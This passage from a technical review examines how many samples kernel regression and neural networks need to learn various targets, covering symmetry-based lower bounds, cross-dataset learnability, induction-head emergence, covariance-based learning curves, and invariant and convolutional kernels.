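Lavie and colleagues argue that a fully connected network would need on the order of L samples to learn the target that softmax attention learns from a constant number. When tokens are coded as +1 and −1, flipping signs or permuting positions leaves the fully connected network's kernel unchanged, so all L linear functions have the same eigenvalue, including the average of all tokens. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so swapping +1 and −1 at only one position changes its kernel, and the average can have a different eigenvalue from the other linear functions.

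This comparison requires data whose distribution also stays the same under sign flips, such as independent, equally likely tokens, and the hidden Markov data don't meet this requirement. If p and q are uniform between 0 and 1, tokens at even positions are correlated with one another because they share the same probability, and so are tokens at odd positions. The kernel x·y/L, which is proportional to the linear part of a fully connected network's kernel, then has an eigenvalue of about 1/6 for both the even-position average and the odd-position average at any context length, and 2/(3L) for the remaining linear functions. A fully connected network can therefore learn the even-position average from a constant number of samples on these data, so the transformer loses its advantage.

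The evidence of a gap is firmer for a different task and for networks that adapt to it. Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025) study targets that depend on only a few tokens, whose positions the prompt specifies, in *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* They prove that a one-layer transformer with at least as many heads as relevant tokens can learn such a target from a number of samples almost independent of the sequence length N. Feedforward networks of any size need at least on the order of Nd samples, where d is the dimension of a token. In their experiments with d = 10, feedforward networks also needed many more samples as sequences grew longer.

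### A test with a finite network

Lavie and colleagues tested whether the infinite-width predictions apply to a finite network trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The network had linear attention and a nonlinear fully connected part. They trained it on 8,000 samples with p and q between 0 and 0.4, using a batch size of 50 and a learning rate of 0.001, for 10,000 epochs, or 1.6 million steps.

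The network's outputs were close to those of exact Gaussian-process regression. They also stayed close to the true probabilities well outside the training range, becoming slightly less accurate only when the true probability exceeded about 0.8. So for this architecture, neither finite width nor ordinary gradient descent moved the predictions far from the kernel's.

However, the experiment used only one training-set size, so it cannot show how the required number of samples grows with L. It also did not test the constant sample count predicted for softmax, because the network used linear attention. Whether the agreement extends to large transformers remains an open question.

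### Word order in WikiText-2

Language does not have exact permutation symmetry, because some orderings of a sentence are more likely than others. Lavie and colleagues asked whether simple statistics of text are still close to symmetric. They took about 10,000 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and trimmed each one to 101 tokens.

For each word, they recorded where it occurred in a passage and split the record into waves along the sequence, like the Fourier modes on a circle. Mode 0 counts the word's occurrences, and the other 100 modes describe how they vary with position. For each mode, they computed a matrix of correlations between all pairs of words. Under exact symmetry, modes 1 to 100 belong to the standard irrep and must have identical matrices, while mode 0 belongs to the trivial irrep and can differ.

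The text came close to this pattern. The matrices for the sampled nonzero modes were similar to one another and had almost identical distributions of eigenvalues. Mode 0's cosine similarity to these modes was about 0.6 lower than their similarity to one another. The baseline consisted of passages whose words were drawn independently with the same frequencies as in WikiText-2, which makes the symmetry exact. The nonzero modes were measurably more alike in the baseline than in the real text, so the symmetry of the text is only approximate.

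The test is not very sensitive to word order, though. In the baseline, word frequencies alone determine the matrices for the nonzero modes. Real text has the same contribution, plus one from correlations between words at different positions. When the correlations contribute little compared with word frequencies, the matrices look alike, even if the correlations depend strongly on distance. Exact symmetry also implies that different modes are uncorrelated, but there were too few passages to check this.

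Other measurements show that the distance between tokens matters. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) finds that correlations between tokens weaken with the distance n between them as n^(−β), and predicts that the number of samples needed to detect them is proportional to n^(2β). Under exact permutation symmetry, the correlation would be the same at every distance and β would be zero. The paper combines β with a second exponent, which describes how quickly a longer context reduces the uncertainty about the next token, to predict how fast a language model's error falls with more data. The prediction has no fitted parameters, and the results from trained models were consistent with it.

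The WikiText-2 analysis also covers only linear functions of the tokens (first-order features), so Lavie and colleagues apply their scaling laws to text only for linear targets or for up to about L samples. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it, depend on pairs of context tokens. Testing the symmetry for them would require measuring higher-order correlations.

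## Image and text data that lack the kernel's symmetry

The word statistics of WikiText-2 nearly shared a symmetry of the kernel, but most real data do not. A photograph can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per pixel. A fully connected network's kernel has the same value for two such points if we rotate both together, but an arbitrary rotation turns a photograph into something like static, which a collection of photographs never contains. Because the data lack the kernel's rotational symmetry, the functions in a family can have different eigenvalues, and trace/D no longer limits each of them.

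Lavie and Ringel avoided this problem in their bound on parity by training on the corners of a cube and measuring the result on a sphere. The same method works for any dataset.

### Training on one distribution, measuring on another

Lavie and Ringel leave the training data unchanged and introduce an auxiliary distribution q with all the kernel's symmetries. For a fully connected network and inputs scaled to the same length, q is uniform on a sphere. The kernel's eigenfunctions under q are the spherical harmonics, and the bound λ ≤ trace/D holds.

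Let u be an eigenfunction on q with eigenvalue λ and mean square 1, g the target, and f̂ the function that the regression learns from the real data. The cross-dataset learnability of u is

C = E_q[u(x)f̂(x)] / E_q[u(x)g(x)],

the fraction of the target's u component that f̂ reproduces, as measured on q. Unlike ordinary learnability, C can be negative or greater than 1, because q includes inputs far from the training data, where the prediction may overshoot. Good recovery therefore means a value close to 1, and a larger value is not better.

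Their theorem covers any training set D of n samples whose inputs lie in the support of q:

C ≤ (λn/σ²) · √(E_D[u²] E_D[g²]) / |E_q[ug]|,

where E_D is an average over the training inputs. Reaching C = 1 − ε therefore requires

n ≥ (σ²(1 − ε)/λ) · |E_q[ug]| / √(E_D[u²] E_D[g²]).

Only the second factor depends on the dataset. If the target is u, this factor is 1/E_D[u²]. The minimum number of samples is therefore four times smaller on a dataset where u has mean square 4 than on one where it has mean square 1.

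The proof starts from the Mercer expansion k(x, y) = Σ λₘuₘ(x)uₘ(y). The eigenfunctions and eigenvalues come from averages over q, but the expansion holds at every pair of points in the support of q, including the training points. If we insert it into the formula for f̂, multiply by u and average over q, every term but one vanishes:

E_q[uf̂] = λ Σᵢⱼ u(xᵢ)[(K + σ²I)⁻¹]ᵢⱼ g(xⱼ).

The double sum is the dot product of two vectors, the values of u at the n training points and (K + σ²I)⁻¹g. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most the product of their lengths. The first length is √(n E_D[u²]). Since K has no negative eigenvalues, the second is at most √(n E_D[g²])/σ². Multiplying the resulting bound by λ and dividing by |E_q[ug]| gives the theorem.

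The derivation uses no approximations, and the result holds for each training set separately. The inequality DL ≤ n, in contrast, needs symmetric data and an average over training sets. Choosing training inputs to suit u increases E_D[u²] and so weakens the bound.

On a sphere, no dataset can weaken the bound for a whole family at once. If u₁, …, u_D is an orthonormal basis of the family, the sum of their squares equals D at every point, because rotations leave the sum unchanged and can carry any point to any other. The mean squares of these functions over any training set therefore average exactly 1, and the expected value of E_D[u²] for a target drawn at random from the family is also 1. But a target of practical interest is not a random draw, and it may be much larger on the data than on the rest of the sphere.

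### A dataset confined to a line

A linear example shows how the norms take the data into account. The kernel is k(x, y) = x·y/d in d dimensions, and under q the coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Each coordinate is an eigenfunction on q with eigenvalue 1/d, and the trace is 1. The training inputs vary only along the first axis, with variance d, so the trace on the data is also 1. The target is the first coordinate, x₁.

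On these data the kernel has a single nonzero eigenvalue, equal to 1. By the simple learnability formula, the regression recovers the fraction

1/(1 + σ²/n) = n/(n + σ²)

of the target. The fitted function is a multiple of x₁, so this fraction is the same on q as on the data, and half of the target takes σ² samples. Lavie and Ringel's printed formulas for this example have n/σ² in place of σ²/n, which would make learnability fall as the data grow. This appears to be a misprint, since their general formula and their count of σ² samples are both correct.

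In the bound, λ = 1/d and E_D[u²] = d, so the factors of d cancel and n ≥ σ²(1 − ε), or σ²/2 samples for half of the target. If the data came from q, the same regression would need σ²d samples. With d = 1,000, confining the data to the line reduces the number of samples needed to learn the target by a factor of 1,000, and the bound falls by the same factor.

The exact number of samples in this example is σ²(1 − ε)/ε, so the bound is too low by a factor of 1/ε. This factor is two for recovering half of the target and ten for recovering 90%.

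### From the auxiliary distribution back to the data

People usually want a low error on real data, and this error can be very different from the error on q. If p is the real distribution, the error on p is at most the error on q times the largest value of p(x)/q(x), and the same holds with p and q exchanged. Lavie and Ringel state bounds that use average ratios instead of the largest ones, but an average ratio is not enough to bound the error. Suppose there are only two inputs, and the first has probability 0.01 under q and 0.001 under p. A predictor that is wrong by 1 at the first input and correct at the second has a squared error of 0.01 on q and 0.001 on p. The error on q is ten times the error on p, while the average of q/p over q is only 1.08.

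Photographs occupy a tiny part of the sphere, so the largest ratio is very large and the conversion gives almost no information about them. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the bound predicts learning on real images.

### Experiments with images

Lavie and Ringel first tested the theorem on symmetric data, with 10,000 inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in eight dimensions. They ran exact kernel regression on random harmonics of degrees one, two and four, using the kernel of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The bound was close to the measured cross-dataset learnability before and around the point where learning began, even for a single training set.

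Lavie and Ringel then used images from CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They reduced each image to 18 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. These numbers captured about 80% of the variance, and 18 is roughly the intrinsic dimension others have estimated for such datasets. They centred the reduced images and scaled each one to length 1. In 18 dimensions there are 18 linear harmonics, 170 quadratic and 5,814 quartic.

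On perfectly symmetric data, a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases would need about 30 times as many samples for a quadratic target as for a linear one, and over 400 times as many for a quartic as for a quadratic, with the same ridge. On all three image datasets, the regression also learned the linear targets first, then the quadratic, then the quartic, with clear gaps between them.

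For each target, Lavie and Ringel marked the range of sample sizes that the bound gives for recovering 30% to 100% of it, which spans a factor of about three. In most cases, ordinary learnability, measured on test images, met the bound within this range. They also whitened the images, rescaling the 18 directions to equal variance. This brought the data closer to the auxiliary distribution, and cross-dataset learnability then closely matched ordinary learnability.

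The experiments tested kernel regression on random polynomials of real images. They did not involve trained networks or the images' real labels. Random targets also favour agreement between datasets, since the expected value of E_D[u²] is 1 for any images on the sphere. Labels such as "cat" and "dog" could correlate with the structure of the photographs in a way that random polynomials do not. Lavie and Ringel conclude that a fully connected network in the kernel regime is unlikely to learn a classifier with high-degree components on these datasets, unless those components are far larger on the images than on the whole sphere. The experiments do not show how often this is true of real labels.

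### Where the bound says little

The bound on C grows in proportion to n, while learnability levels off. On symmetric data, with a large ridge, the bound reaches 1 when the true learnability is 1/2 and gives no information beyond that point. It can therefore indicate when learning might begin, but not how many samples give an accurate fit.

The bound is also loose for a target spread over many eigenfunctions. Suppose a target with mean square 1 has equal parts in M eigenfunctions on q. Then E_q[ug] is 1/√M for each eigenfunction, so the minimum number of samples is √M times lower than for a target that consists of that eigenfunction alone, which makes it 100 times too low when M is 10,000.

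Lavie and Ringel suggest treating the sum of all components with eigenvalues below a threshold as a single feature. The bound then keeps its form, with the threshold in place of λ. This works if these components make up a fixed share of the target and are nearly uncorrelated over the training inputs. But if they all peak at the same training inputs, the bound weakens again.

At zero ridge, the minimum number of samples is zero. The effective ridge solves this problem for learnability measured on the data distribution, but calculating this ridge requires the eigenvalues on the real data, which the method is designed to avoid. Lavie and Ringel leave open whether one can define an effective ridge from the eigenvalues on q alone.

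### Copying the previous token

The bound applies unusually cleanly to a text task in which a transformer in the kernel regime must output, at each position, the token from the position before it. An attention head that does this is called a copying head. Let L be the context length and V the number of words in the vocabulary. Each token is encoded as a list of V numbers, with a 1 for the word that occurs and 0 elsewhere.

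For q, Lavie and Ringel make all tokens independent and all words equally likely. We can then permute the positions, as in the earlier analysis of transformers, and also relabel the words. The hardest part of the target is the function that indicates whether a particular word occurs at a particular position, minus its averages over positions and over words. The two symmetries together mix it with (L − 1)(V − 1) independent functions. With 100 positions and 1,000 words, that is 98,901 functions with a single eigenvalue. For a kernel with trace 1 and large L and V, the bound becomes

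n ≳ σ²(1 − ε)LV.

The training data can be any text, including natural language with strong dependencies between words. Every position holds exactly one word, so the mean square of the target is the same for all text, and the mean square of the hard feature is never much larger than it is under q. The dataset factor is therefore always at least about 1, and only the factor σ²/λ matters.

### Comparison with induction heads

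Copying is one part of an induction head, which consists of two attention heads in different layers. The first copies information from each token to the token after it, and the second uses this information to find what followed the current token earlier in the text. Lavie and Ringel cite an observation that transformers need about 10⁹ tokens to form induction heads. They note that these models had a context of L = 8,192 tokens and a vocabulary of V = 2¹⁶ = 65,536, so LV is about 0.5 × 10⁹. They use this to show that the task needs a very large number of samples, but do not present it as a prediction.

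Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked 34 transformers during training for *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Induction heads appeared abruptly in every model with more than one layer. At the same time, the training loss showed a bump and the model gained most of its ability to use earlier text for prediction. The main text places this change between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, while the details for the small models give about 1 to 3 billion. The models never saw the same data twice, so these figures also measure how much distinct data they had seen.

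The two numbers look similar only because they are in different units. The theorem's n counts training examples, each of which is a whole sequence in the derivation for copying heads, whereas Olsson and colleagues count tokens. The table converts both figures, with the ridge and the trace set to 1 and ε close to 0.

| | Sequences of 8,192 tokens | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bound for copying heads | 540 million | 4.4 trillion |
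| Induction heads, small models | 120,000 to 370,000 | 1 to 3 billion |
| Induction heads, main text | 310,000 to 610,000 | 2.5 to 5 billion |

In the same units, the bound is about 900 to 4,400 times the observed figure. A valid lower bound cannot exceed the observed figure, so at least one of the bound's assumptions fails for these models.

One such assumption is that the ridge equals 1, but nothing in the training of a language model fixes it at that value. Language models predict probabilities for the next token, so their loss is not the squared error of kernel regression and has no direct counterpart to the noise variance σ². A ridge below about 0.0002 would bring the bound under all the observed figures. Because the ridge could take any small value, the formula does not predict a particular number of samples.

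The models also lack the symmetry, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Lavie and Ringel omit this restriction from their calculation. In another experiment, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each token's key, the vector that other tokens compare with their own query, became an adjustable mixture of its own key and the previous token's. This builds the order of neighbouring tokens into the network. With this change, even a one-layer model developed strong in-context learning, and a two-layer model went through the transition earlier. Both results fit the idea that treating all positions alike makes copying hard to learn, though the change also removes the need to combine two layers.

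Finally, the models may have left the kernel regime, in which case the bound does not apply.

How the transition moves with context length L is a better test than a single number, because a fixed ridge cancels out. At fixed vocabulary size, the bound requires sequences in proportion to L, and so tokens in proportion to L². *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that longer contexts slow the emergence of induction heads, which agrees with the bound in direction. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) finds that with longer contexts, induction heads form after more tokens but fewer training steps. At a fixed number of sequences per step, fewer steps means fewer sequences, whereas the bound requires more sequences as context length grows.

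The same paper finds that batch size also shifts the transition, even when the transition is measured in tokens. Kernel regression's solution does not depend on batch size, so part of the delay must come from the training process. The dataset also matters. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum reports that a model easily learned induction on synthetic data with a context of only four tokens. He attributes the required context length mainly to how useful induction is on a given dataset.

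The 10⁹-token figure is therefore weak evidence for the copying bound. The bound still shows that a transformer kernel with full permutation symmetry and a ridge that is not tiny would need an enormous amount of text to learn to copy.

### Learning curves from the covariance of the data

A symmetric auxiliary distribution gives a minimum number of samples that holds for almost any dataset, but not the actual number needed. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) estimate the actual number in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*. They model the data's departure from symmetry by treating the data as Gaussian with a different variance in each direction.

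Let γ₁, γ₂, … be the variances of the data along the principal components, and z₁, z₂, … the coordinates along these directions, scaled to variance 1. On a sphere of the data's typical radius, a rotationally symmetric kernel is a power series Σ c_ℓ(x·y)^ℓ/ℓ!. Their approximation says that the eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials in the coordinates, and that the eigenvalue of a polynomial with degree a₁ in z₁, a₂ in z₂ and so on is

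λ = c_ℓ · γ₁^a₁ · γ₂^a₂ · …, with ℓ = a₁ + a₂ + …

The Hermite polynomials, up to scale, begin 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z. They appear because each power in the series contributes much less than the one before. In one dimension, the largest term gives the constant function as the first eigenfunction, and the next term gives z. The term after that adds z², which becomes z² − 1 after subtracting its overlap with the constant to make the two orthogonal.

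If all the variances equal γ, every polynomial of degree ℓ has the eigenvalue c_ℓγ^ℓ, and the families return. Unequal variances split them. For the kernel exp(x·y), every c_ℓ is 1. With variances of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.0001 along three directions, the approximate eigenvalues are:

| Function | Degree | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 0.1 |
| z₂ | 1 | 0.01 |
| z₁² − 1 | 2 | 0.01 |
| z₁z₂ | 2 | 0.001 |
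| z₁³ − 3z₁ | 3 | 0.001 |
| z₃ | 1 | 0.0001 |

At a fixed ridge, a cubic function along the first direction now needs about a tenth as many samples as a linear function along the third. On a uniform sphere, with this kernel, every linear function would need fewer samples than any cubic one. For data confined to a line, c₁ is 1/d and γ₁ is d, so the formula gives the exact eigenvalue, 1.

Karkada and colleagues prove the approximation for Gaussian data in two limits, a very wide Gaussian kernel and a power series whose coefficients fall off very fast. For real data, they test it empirically. It fails for narrow kernels because their higher powers are too large. For kernels that are not smooth where the two inputs coincide, it also fails if too few directions carry most of the variance. They measure this with the effective dimension (Σγᵢ)²/Σγᵢ², and a value of about 20 was usually enough for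 the Laplace kernel, exp(−|x − y|/w). The approximation also became less accurate as the data became less Gaussian, from CIFAR-10 through photographs of house numbers to MNIST and a table of mushroom characteristics, so the method suits complicated images better than simple ones.

They predict a learning curve by inserting these eigenvalues and the target's coefficients on the Hermite polynomials into the effective-ridge equations. Real data violate the assumptions behind those equations, but *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction* (2022) notes that this type of prediction works very well on image benchmarks.

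In one test, Karkada and colleagues used the Laplace kernel to learn polynomial targets of degrees one to four on ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. For each target, they compared the predicted and measured numbers of samples at which the squared error falls to 0.5. The two agreed closely from roughly ten to ten thousand samples, without any fitted constants. When they replaced the different variances of CIFAR-like images with a single common variance, the predicted curves no longer matched, so the departure from symmetry strongly affects the learning curve here.

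They also predicted learning curves for real labels, which Lavie and Ringel's experiments did not include. The tasks included separating dogs from all other classes, wild animals from domesticated ones, and odd house numbers from even ones. The predicted curves followed the measured ones well in the settings they chose, but for the Laplace kernel this was true only when every image was scaled to the same length.

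For real labels, the predictions require the target's coefficients as well as the covariance. Karkada and colleagues estimated each target's coefficients from 80,000 labelled samples, more than most of the training sets whose performance they predicted. They note that finding the full expansion of a target is as hard as learning it. The method therefore explains a learning curve from the structure of the data and target, but cannot replace collecting labels. The coefficients apply to every rotationally symmetric kernel, so they can be estimated once and reused to predict the results of many kernels.

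### The order in which trained networks learn polynomials

Karkada and colleagues also tested whether these eigenvalues are relevant to networks that learn features. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with two hidden layers of width 8,192, each to fit one Hermite polynomial on either Gaussian data or CIFAR-like images. Every training step used 1,024 new samples. They checked that the first-layer weights had shifted towards the directions the target depends on, which would not happen in the kernel regime.

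The networks learned the polynomials in the order that the kernel eigenvalues predict. The training time needed to reach a squared error of 0.1, measured as steps times learning rate, was proportional to λ^(−1/2), where λ is the polynomial's eigenvalue. When Karkada and colleagues rescaled the networks' outputs to keep training in the kernel regime, the time was proportional to λ^(−1), as the theory requires. A polynomial whose eigenvalue is 10,000 times smaller takes 10,000 times as long to learn in the kernel regime, but only about 100 times as long when the network learns features. The exponent stayed at −1/2 when they changed the width, depth, learning rate, batch size and data variances. It changed to about −0.4 when they pushed the networks further from the kernel regime, and they suspect that this value depends on the other settings.

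Because every step used the same number of new samples, these times also show how the number of samples seen grew at a fixed learning rate. A network that reuses its samples might need fewer, so the times do not give the smallest training set needed to learn each polynomial.

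## Kernels with invariance or locality built in

In the cases so far, the kernel came from a standard architecture and determined which targets needed many samples. If we know that a label stays the same when an image shifts, or that it depends mainly on neighbouring pixels, we can choose an architecture whose kernel has different eigenvalues. Invariance removes most of the functions from each family, while locality splits a large family into smaller ones.

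### Averaging a kernel over a group

Suppose a kernel k and the data share a finite symmetry group G with |G| members. Transforming one of the two inputs by every g in G and averaging gives an invariant kernel:

k_G(x, y) = (1/|G|) Σ k(gx, y), summed over all g in G.

If u is an eigenfunction of k with eigenvalue λ, then

E_y[k_G(x, y)u(y)] = (1/|G|) Σ λu(gx) = λū(x),

where ū is the average of u over the group. If u is invariant, ū equals u and the eigenvalue is still λ. If u averages to zero over the group, its new eigenvalue is zero. Every function in an eigenspace is the sum of an invariant function and one that averages to zero, so the new kernel keeps the invariant functions with their old eigenvalues and discards the rest. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, state this for dot-product kernels on a sphere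 and groups that permute the coordinates.

The discarded functions no longer contribute to the trace, so each remaining function has a larger share of it. Averaging does not change λ, but it lowers the effective ridge R because fewer unlearned functions contribute to R. This reduces R/λ, the number of samples needed for learnability 1/2.

Training on transformed copies of the data has the same effect. Suppose we add every transformed copy of each example, with the same label, and use the original kernel with ridge δ. Averaging a candidate function over the group never increases its penalty or its error on this enlarged set, so the best function is invariant. An invariant function makes the same error on all |G| copies of an example, so its total error is |G| times its error on the original examples. Regression on the original data with kernel k_G and ridge δ/|G| therefore gives the same solution.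 Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, credit this equivalence to work from 2019 and note that using the averaged kernel requires less computation, because its kernel matrix stays n × n.

Mei and colleagues prove that averaging the predictions after training does not significantly change the error between the steps of the learning curve. For example, if the original kernel has learned the target's linear part and almost none of its quadratic part, the average of its predictions also lacks the quadratic part.

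### Counting the functions that survive cyclic shifts

Take signals of 101 pixels, each +1 or −1, with all signals equally likely. The group consists of the 101 cyclic shifts, each of which moves all pixels by the same number of places, wrapping around at the end.

The eigenfunctions of a fully connected network's kernel are products of distinct pixels, and shifting the image turns one product into another. Because the number of pixels, 101, is prime, a product of 1 to 100 pixels returns to itself only after 101 shifts. These products therefore fall into groups of 101, and each group has one invariant combination, the sum of its members. For products of two pixels, these sums are the 50 functions Σ xᵢxᵢ₊ₛ, one for each separation s from 1 to 50.

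| Degree | Products | Invariant functions | Minimum samples, original kernel | Minimum samples, averaged kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| 2 | 5,050 | 50 | 2,525 | 25 |
| 3 | 166,650 | 1,650 | 83,325 | 825 |
| 4 | 4,082,925 | 40,425 | 2,041,463 | 20,213 |

The minimum sample counts are for reaching a learnability of 1/2. For the original kernel, symmetry makes the minimum apply to every function in the family. For the averaged kernel, the conservation law limits only the average learnability of the invariant functions of a given degree, because the remaining symmetries need not mix them all.

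The gain from averaging depends on the ridge. Suppose the original kernel has trace 1, with a share of 0.2 in degree two and 0.1 in higher degrees. With zero ridge, the effective-ridge formula gives about 5,050 samples for a quadratic function with the original kernel and 50 with the averaged one, the full factor of 101. With a ridge of 0.1, the two kernels need 7,575 and 2,575 samples, a factor of only about three, because averaging makes the unlearned part of the kernel 101 times smaller but leaves the explicit ridge unchanged. If we also divide the ridge by 101, the averaged kernel needs 75 samples, which restores the factor of 101. Mei and colleagues shrink the ridge in this way in their theorems.

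### A gain that is a power of the dimension

Mei and colleagues consider groups for which averaging reduces the number of independent polynomials of each degree by a factor of order d^α, where d is the input dimension. For α up to 1, they prove that an averaged kernel learns an invariant polynomial of degree ℓ from slightly more than d^(ℓ−α) samples, while the original kernel needs slightly more than d^ℓ. The result holds for any given invariant target when the inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere or on the corners of a cube. For groups other than cyclic shifts, the proof also requires a polynomial activation function.

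Cyclic shifts in one or two dimensions have α = 1. If the target is invariant only to horizontal shifts of a √d × √d image, α = 1/2. In both cases the gain is about the size of the group.

But a larger group does not always give a larger gain. In one of their examples, the input is a continuous signal described by d Fourier coefficients, and the group contains shifts by any distance. This group is infinite, but α is still 1. A shift multiplies each complex Fourier coefficient by a phase that depends on its frequency. A product of k coefficients is therefore invariant only if the phases cancel, which requires the frequencies, with suitable signs, to sum to zero. Choosing k − 1 of the frequencies leaves only a few choices for the last one, so the condition reduces the number of products by a factor of order d.

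The experiments in this paper use kernel regression, not trained networks. The inputs had d = 30 dimensions, the labels were noiseless and the ridge was zero. The three targets were sums over all positions of xᵢ, xᵢxᵢ₊₁ and xᵢxᵢ₊₁xᵢ₊₂. With the tangent kernel of a five-layer ReLU network, the errors dropped at sample sizes of order d, d² and d³ respectively. When that kernel was averaged over shifts, they dropped at order 1, d and d².

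Mei and colleagues also shifted each MNIST digit by a random amount, using the 60,000 training images. The averaged kernel needed far fewer samples than the kernel without averaging to reach the same classification error. They estimated the gain from the horizontal distance between the two learning curves, then repeated the test keeping only the images' strongest Fourier components, varying the number kept from 20 to 784. As they had expected, the gain first grew in proportion to the number of components and then levelled off, because the weaker components have little variance and add little to the effective dimension of the data.

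### When the gain reaches the size of the group

Bietti and colleagues keep the dimension fixed and let the number of samples n grow. They prove that the averaged kernel with n samples has the same error bound as the original kernel with n/ν samples, where ν is roughly the largest fraction of functions that survive averaging at the degrees the regression is learning with n samples. The gain, a factor of 1/ν, depends on n because those degrees do.

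For harmonics of degree k, the surviving fraction is

(1/|G|) Σ E_x[P_k(x·gx)],

where P_k is the Gegenbauer polynomial of degree k, scaled so that P_k(1) = 1. The identity leaves x·gx equal to 1, so it contributes exactly 1/|G|. For any other g, P_k oscillates ever faster over the range of x·gx as k grows, and its average tends to zero. The fraction therefore approaches 1/|G| at high degree, and the gain approaches |G|.

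At low degree the gain can be far below this limit. The group of permutations of 12 coordinates has 479 million members. Averaging over them leaves one of 12 linear harmonics, one of 77 quadratic, two of 352 cubic and three of 1,287 quartic ones, so a regression that is still learning quartic functions gains a factor of only a few hundred. Swapping two coordinates leaves the other ten in place, so many low-degree functions hardly change, and only high-degree functions are sensitive to every permutation. A cyclic shift moves all the coordinates, so the gain from cyclic shifts reaches its limit at a much lower degree.

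Their experiments again used only kernel regression, with up to 5,000 training samples and a ridge parameter tuned on another 5,000. In six dimensions, with a target invariant to all permutations, averaging over all 720 permutations helped more than averaging over smaller groups. In 12 dimensions, they compared cyclic shifts within blocks of two coordinates (a group of 64 elements) with cyclic shifts within blocks of six (a group of 36). The improvement appeared at a larger sample size for the blocks of two, as the theory predicts.

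The target can be only approximately invariant. Bietti and colleagues also average over sets of permutations that resemble small deformations of a signal but do not form a group. One such set has at least 1.714ᵈ members, and the limiting gain grows exponentially with d, though more slowly for smoother kernels.

### Continuous groups

A continuous group can lower the dimension of the problem. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, treat all inputs that the group can turn into one another as a single point. These points form the quotient space. If it has dimension q and volume V, and the target has s derivatives of bounded size, the error falls as

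(σ²V/n)^(s/(s + q/2)),

up to constants, where σ² is the variance of the label noise. They prove that no other method can improve on this rate for all such targets. A finite group leaves q unchanged and divides the volume by |G|, which has the same effect as |G| times as many samples. A continuous group can reduce q, which changes the exponent.

For example, if a function on the sphere in three dimensions is invariant to rotations about the vertical axis, it depends only on height, so q falls from 2 to 1. With s = 2, the exponent rises from 0.67 to 0.8. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 then takes about 320 times as many samples, rather than 1,000 times as many.

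The proof counts invariant eigenfunctions of the Laplace operator, which on a circle are sines and cosines. The count has to cover a range of eigenvalues, because a single eigenvalue may have no invariant eigenfunctions. For example, on a torus with angles a and b, let the group contain the half-turn a → a + π. The waves e^(i(ka + lb)) with odd k change sign under this half-turn, so they are not invariant. Some eigenvalues have only waves with odd k, and so have no invariant eigenfunctions, even though about half of all the waves are invariant. Tahmasebi and Jegelka report no experiments in their main text.

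### Why the curse of dimensionality remains

The curse of dimensionality is the rapid growth in the number of samples needed as the input dimension increases. For invariant targets assumed only to have bounded slope, Bietti and colleagues obtain an error that falls as n^(−2/(d+1)) with n samples in d dimensions. They prove that, under these assumptions, no method can improve on this error by more than a constant factor. In 100 dimensions, halving the error takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ times as many samples. Invariance to 100 cyclic shifts divides the number of samples needed for any given error by at most 100, but doesn't change this ratio.

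A finite group, however large, only multiplies the effective sample size. Continuous groups improve the exponent, but usually only slightly. Tahmasebi and Jegelka give the example of a cloud of m points in space whose label does not depend on the cloud's position or orientation. Invariance reduces the dimension from 3m to 3m − 6, or from 300 to 294 for 100 points.

For polynomials of degree ℓ, cyclic invariance lowers the number of samples needed from order d^ℓ to order d^(ℓ−1), so each additional degree still multiplies the number by about d. In the 101-pixel example, counting a pattern and its shifted copies as one still leaves 1,650 different patterns of three pixels, most of which connect pixels that are far apart.

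### Local kernels split large families

A convolutional network applies small filters to patches of the image, and later layers combine the outputs of neighbouring patches. If the patches don't overlap and the network has no pooling, which would average its outputs over positions, the kernel depends on x and y only through the similarity of each patch of x to the corresponding patch of y. Applying the same rotation to the pixel values of one patch in both inputs leaves the kernel unchanged, but a rotation that mixes pixels from different patches generally changes it. The kernel therefore has fewer symmetries than that of a fully connected network, and a smaller symmetry group can split a family.

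Without pooling, the kernel in the infinite-width limit is the same whether or not the filters share weights across positions, so the change in the eigenvalues comes from the local connections alone.

In *Eigenspace Restructuring*, Xiao (2022) calculates how the eigenvalues depend on the network's connections. For example, a convolutional network for a 256-pixel image could have a first layer that covers patches of 4 pixels and three later layers that each combine 4 neighbouring units, forming blocks of 16, 64 and then 256 pixels. For a fully connected network, the 32,895 quadratic functions on a sphere in 256 dimensions form one family. For the convolutional network, if each patch has a fixed length, 63 of these functions become constant and the rest split into four families.

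| Position of the two pixels | Number of functions | Exponent | 256 to that exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same patch of 4 | 576 | 1.25 | 1,024 |
| Same block of 16, different patches | 1,536 | 1.5 | 4,096 |
| Same block of 64, different blocks of 16 | 6,144 | 1.75 | 16,384 |
| Different blocks of 64 | 24,576 | 2 | 65,536 |

The exponent is what Xiao calls the learning index. An eigenfunction with index r has an eigenvalue of order d^(−r), where d is the number of pixels. The index has two parts:

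- The frequency index grows with the degree of the polynomial. Here it is 1/4 per degree, because a patch has d^(1/4) pixels. In a fully connected network it is 1 per degree.
- The spatial index measures how far apart the patches are in the network. We draw the smallest tree that connects the patches to the output and add 1/4 for each connection in the three later layers. Each of these connections leads into a unit that averages over d^(1/4) others, so it reduces the eigenvalue by that factor.

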